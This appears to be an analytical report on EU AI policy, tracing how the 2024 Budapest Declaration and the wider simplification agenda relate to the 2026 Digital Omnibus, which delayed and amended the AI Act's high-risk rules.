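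Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The experts' first draft had covered all three subjects two years earlier.

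The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it has only requested information and is still assessing the replies. A company found to have broken the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

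The outcome may depend on whether the Act applies to testing inside a company. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, since it covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. But a company could argue that this duty begins only once it puts a model on the market.

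## The competitiveness agenda and the Budapest Declaration (September to December 2024)

Competitiveness was the first of the Hungarian presidency's seven priorities, and its best-known result was the Budapest Declaration of 8 November 2024. The declaration, issued by the EU's heads of state or government, called for a "simplification revolution" in EU rules but did not mention AI. It matters for AI policy because the Commission later proposed to amend and partly delay the AI Act as part of a wider simplification programme, and the amendment became law in July 2026.

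### A priority older than the presidency

In its programme, the Hungarian Presidency of the Council of the EU described adopting a "New European Competitiveness Deal" as a key priority. The idea came from the European Council, which had called for such a deal at a special meeting on 17 and 18 April 2024, during Belgium's presidency, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency conclusions on the future of European competitiveness* (2024). Hungary's version covered the internal market, small and medium-sized companies, the green and digital transition, international cooperation and stable jobs. The Presidency also promised to follow up on reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi.

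Letta published *Much More than a Market* in April 2024. He argued that national barriers in energy, finance and telecommunications hold European companies back. He also proposed adding a "fifth freedom", for research, innovation, knowledge and education, to the free movement of goods, services, capital and people.

Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered *The Future of European Competitiveness* on 9 September. He attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to technology. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and about 70% of the foundational AI models developed since 2017 came from the United States. The causes he gave included a fragmented market, a shortage of capital for growing companies, and regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital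 networks across the member states.

He cited the AI Act as one example of a law that tries to prevent harm by dictating business practices in advance. He noted that some leading models already exceeded the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. He also wanted the EU to remove the Act's overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Defenders of the Act could point out that none of its duties applied in September 2024, so it cannot have caused a gap that had been growing for two decades, though it could still discourage future investment. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe lags mainly because of its fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting skilled migrants. Draghi's own report supports part of this explanation.

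### TechWeek in Budapest

Hungary's National Economy Ministry held the TechWeek forum in Budapest on 30 September and 1 October, the clearest example of the "thematic events" on AI that the presidency had promised. The programme covered AI's effects on business and the implementation of the AI Act, according to Daily News Hungary's *AI focus of Tech Week in Budapest* (2024).

Hungarian officials did not repeat Draghi's criticism there. Szabolcs Szolnoki, Hungary's representative on the AI Board, said the Act provided a strong legal framework for safe and responsible AI. Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office said its goal was a harmonised internal market for AI. A single EU law addresses complaints about fragmentation by replacing 27 possible national ones, but the market will be harmonised only if national authorities apply that law in the same way.

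Sioli is a senior civil servant, so the Commission's boycott did not prevent her from taking part.

### How AI disappeared from the declaration

The leaders' text changed considerably in the two weeks before the Budapest meeting. The Council's General Secretariat, the permanent staff who serve both the Council and the European Council, sent governments the first version on 24 October. This *Draft Budapest Declaration on the New European Competitiveness Deal* (Council of the EU, 2024) listed AI among the technologies that required "particular attention" in research. In the digital section, leaders would have promised to support AI "ecosystems" across Europe and asked the Commission to use regulatory sandboxes.

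The next draft from the Council of the EU, dated 29 October, kept all three elements. Its research section referred to "disruptive AI technologies". On 2 November, the Council circulated a text half as long, with twelve numbered points in place of the earlier sections.

| Subject | 24 October | 29 October | 2 November | Adopted, 8 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | In the research and digital sections | In the research and digital sections | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
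| Regulatory sandboxes | Requested | Requested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reporting duties | Cut by at least 25%, no date | Cut by at least 25%, no date | Cut by at least 25% "without delay" | Proposals for a cut of at least 25% in the first half of 2025 |
| Technology | A "European Tech Strategy", provisionally by mid-2025 | A package of measures by June 2025 | Proposals by June 2025 | Proposals by June 2025 |
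| Research spending | 4% of GDP, provisionally by 2030 | 3% by 2030 | 3% by 2030 | 3% by 2030 |

The phrase "simplification revolution" first appeared in the draft of 2 November. Three days later, the Council of the EU added the deadline for proposals on reporting duties.

The removal of AI is probably weak evidence of what leaders thought of it, because quantum technology was removed at the same time and the more general term "disruptive technologies" stayed in. Leaders also lowered the target for research spending and dropped a 2027 date for completing the energy union. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised both changes. Dropping the sandboxes had no legal effect on AI, because the AI Act already requires every member state to have at least one.

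The new wording on simplification had more potential to affect the AI Act because it applied to EU regulation in general. The European Council's *Budapest Declaration on the New European Competitiveness Deal* called for an "enabling mindset based on trust" and for an assessment of red tape in every new Commission proposal. The Commission had until mid-2025 to propose cuts to companies' reporting duties, which would take effect only after the Council and the Parliament had passed them.

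### What the declaration could achieve

The Budapest Declaration is a political statement with no legal force. Under the EU treaties, the European Council sets the Union's general direction but cannot legislate. The leaders could therefore ask the Commission for proposals, but the Commission was free to decide what went into them.

Orbán hosted the meeting, and Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, chaired it. *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders on 7-8 November 2024* (Papunen and Torpey, 2024), written for the European Parliament's research service, describes it as an informal meeting and Michel's last in the role. Draghi presented his report to the leaders in person. They disagreed about how to pay for his recommendations, and Germany rejected new common debt. Simplification was probably easier to agree on because it required little public money.

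Hungary's influence on the wording is hard to establish because the General Secretariat issued the drafts, and they do not show which government requested which change. The draft of 29 October opened with the claim that the EU's share of world GDP had halved over the past 20 years. Michel made the same claim in his invitation letter, which suggests that it came from his office. As host, Orbán may well have influenced the discussion, but the declaration was the joint work of 27 leaders.

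### The text Hungary did control

Hungary had a more direct role on 28 November, when it chaired the Competitiveness Council, the meeting of ministers for industry, research and the internal market. The ministers discussed draft conclusions on the Draghi report but did not reach the consensus that formal Council conclusions of this kind need. The presidency instead issued the text in its own name and recorded that 25 of the 27 delegations fully supported it, without naming the other two.

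Presidency conclusions carry less political weight than Council conclusions because they do not state a position that all governments have agreed on. Neither type creates legal duties.

Unlike the declaration, the ministers' text discussed AI. According to the Council of the EU, the 25 delegations agreed that bringing AI into traditional industries could raise productivity and create good jobs, and that high energy prices were slowing its adoption. They did not mention the AI Act. They wanted to cut reporting duties for small companies and start-ups by more than 25%, but "without compromising the policy objectives of existing rules".

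They also asked the Commission to clarify its method for achieving the 25% reduction, which was still unclear after the leaders had endorsed the figure. Without a baseline and a way to measure costs, nobody can tell whether a change to a law counts towards the target. AK Europa objected to the target itself as a "blanket demand". A percentage target does not distinguish useless forms from those that let regulators detect harm.

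### From the Competitiveness Compass to the Digital Omnibus

On 29 January 2025, four weeks after Hungary's term ended, the Commission presented the Competitiveness Compass, its economic strategy for the following years. The Compass was a non-binding communication that promised companies savings of €37.5 billion by 2029, Eunews reported. It included simplification proposals and twelve new laws, but Kroet called the package "sorely lacking in novelty".

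In February 2025, the Commission set out the simplification programme in more detail. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)47* (2025) names "omnibus" packages as the programme's first results. An omnibus is a proposal, or set of proposals, that amends several existing laws together.

The Commission also announced in February that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. It was still a draft in 2024, so Hungary had more power over it than over the finished AI Act, but the Council did not agree a position during Hungary's term or the four presidencies before it. The Commission decided to withdraw the directive because it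 did not expect an agreement.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of what its *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) calls the seventh omnibus. The proposal would link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards or other tools that help companies comply. It would also reduce paperwork for mid-sized companies and give the AI Office more supervisory powers.

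The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, under the Cypriot presidency. The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, and asked for fixed dates so that companies could plan, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It approved the negotiated text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Council followed on 29 June and that the law entered into force on 27 July. Most high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

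### What the new law changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) replaced the link to standards with fixed dates. It also added a ban, so the AI Act now prohibits nine practices instead of eight (European Commission, *AI Act*).

| Rule | Original start | Start under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
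| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The other changes mostly lighten duties without removing them. Companies must still support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. The law narrows the definition of "safety component", so an AI feature that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance does not become high-risk just because it is in a regulated machine. Most AI requirements for machinery will move into the EU's separate machinery law.

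The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The law did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers.

The Commission had proposed dropping the AI literacy duty for companies and giving the task to governments and itself. It had also proposed that providers no longer have to register Annex III systems they have judged not to be high-risk. The Parliament and the Council were more cautious and kept both duties in the final law, in a lighter form.

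### How much came from Budapest

The best evidence linking the Budapest Declaration to the delay of the AI Act is the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules*. It describes the omnibus packages, including the digital one, as a response "to the request from the European Council" and quotes the declaration. But it also credits the Strategic Agenda that EU leaders agreed in June 2024, before Hungary's term. The Council wrote this account afterwards, and it explains the overall simplification programme better than it explains the decision to delay the AI Act.

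Much of that programme existed before the Budapest meeting. The Commission had set the 25% target in 2023. In the European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), von der Leyen traced the programme's momentum to the Draghi and Letta reports. Papunen and Torpey noted in November 2024 that her instructions to the new commissioners already included Draghi's ideas.

The AI delay also had its own causes. In its proposal, the Commission cited missing standards, delays in setting up national authorities and a shortage of bodies to certify products. The recitals of the final law, which give its reasons, repeat these problems and do not mention Budapest. Standards were a particular difficulty, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). In September 2025, Draghi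 called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

The Omnibus also does not closely match what the leaders requested. They wanted proposals on reporting duties in the first half of 2025 and on technology by June. The Commission proposed the AI amendments in November, and these mainly postponed duties such as risk management and human oversight, which go far beyond reporting.

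The declaration most likely made simplification harder to oppose, because all 27 leaders had endorsed it. But the high-risk rules would probably have been delayed anyway, because the standards were not ready. Hungary's own contribution was smaller than the declaration's.

### Simplification or weaker protection

The practical case for the delay is strong. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, and the standards for meeting them were not ready. If the rules had begun in August 2026, companies would have had to interpret them alone and risk a fine if a regulator disagreed. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers for this than small ones can. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million and said it would not lower the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights.

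That last claim is hard to defend for the period of the delay. People whose job or loan applications go through a high-risk system must wait 16 months longer for the Act's safeguards on data quality and human oversight. Some may wait much longer, because a system that reaches the market before the rules begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same system, and the delay gives companies more time to bring systems to market under it.

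The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and had no meaningful alternatives. But the original Act already allowed the Commission to write common specifications when standards were late. Comparing that option with a delay would have shown whether the EU could have kept more of the original timetable.

The wider simplification programme drew similar criticism from the start. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Kim Claes of Friends of the Earth Europe warned the Compass would "dismantle essential safeguards", while the business lobby BusinessEurope welcomed it. Claes spoke months before the Commission proposed any changes to the AI Act. The Omnibus loosened some AI rules, but its new ban on sexual images made without consent clearly increased protection.

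Some critics think it changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding.

The extra time will help only if the standards are published in time. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late, companies will again face a deadline without them in December 2027.
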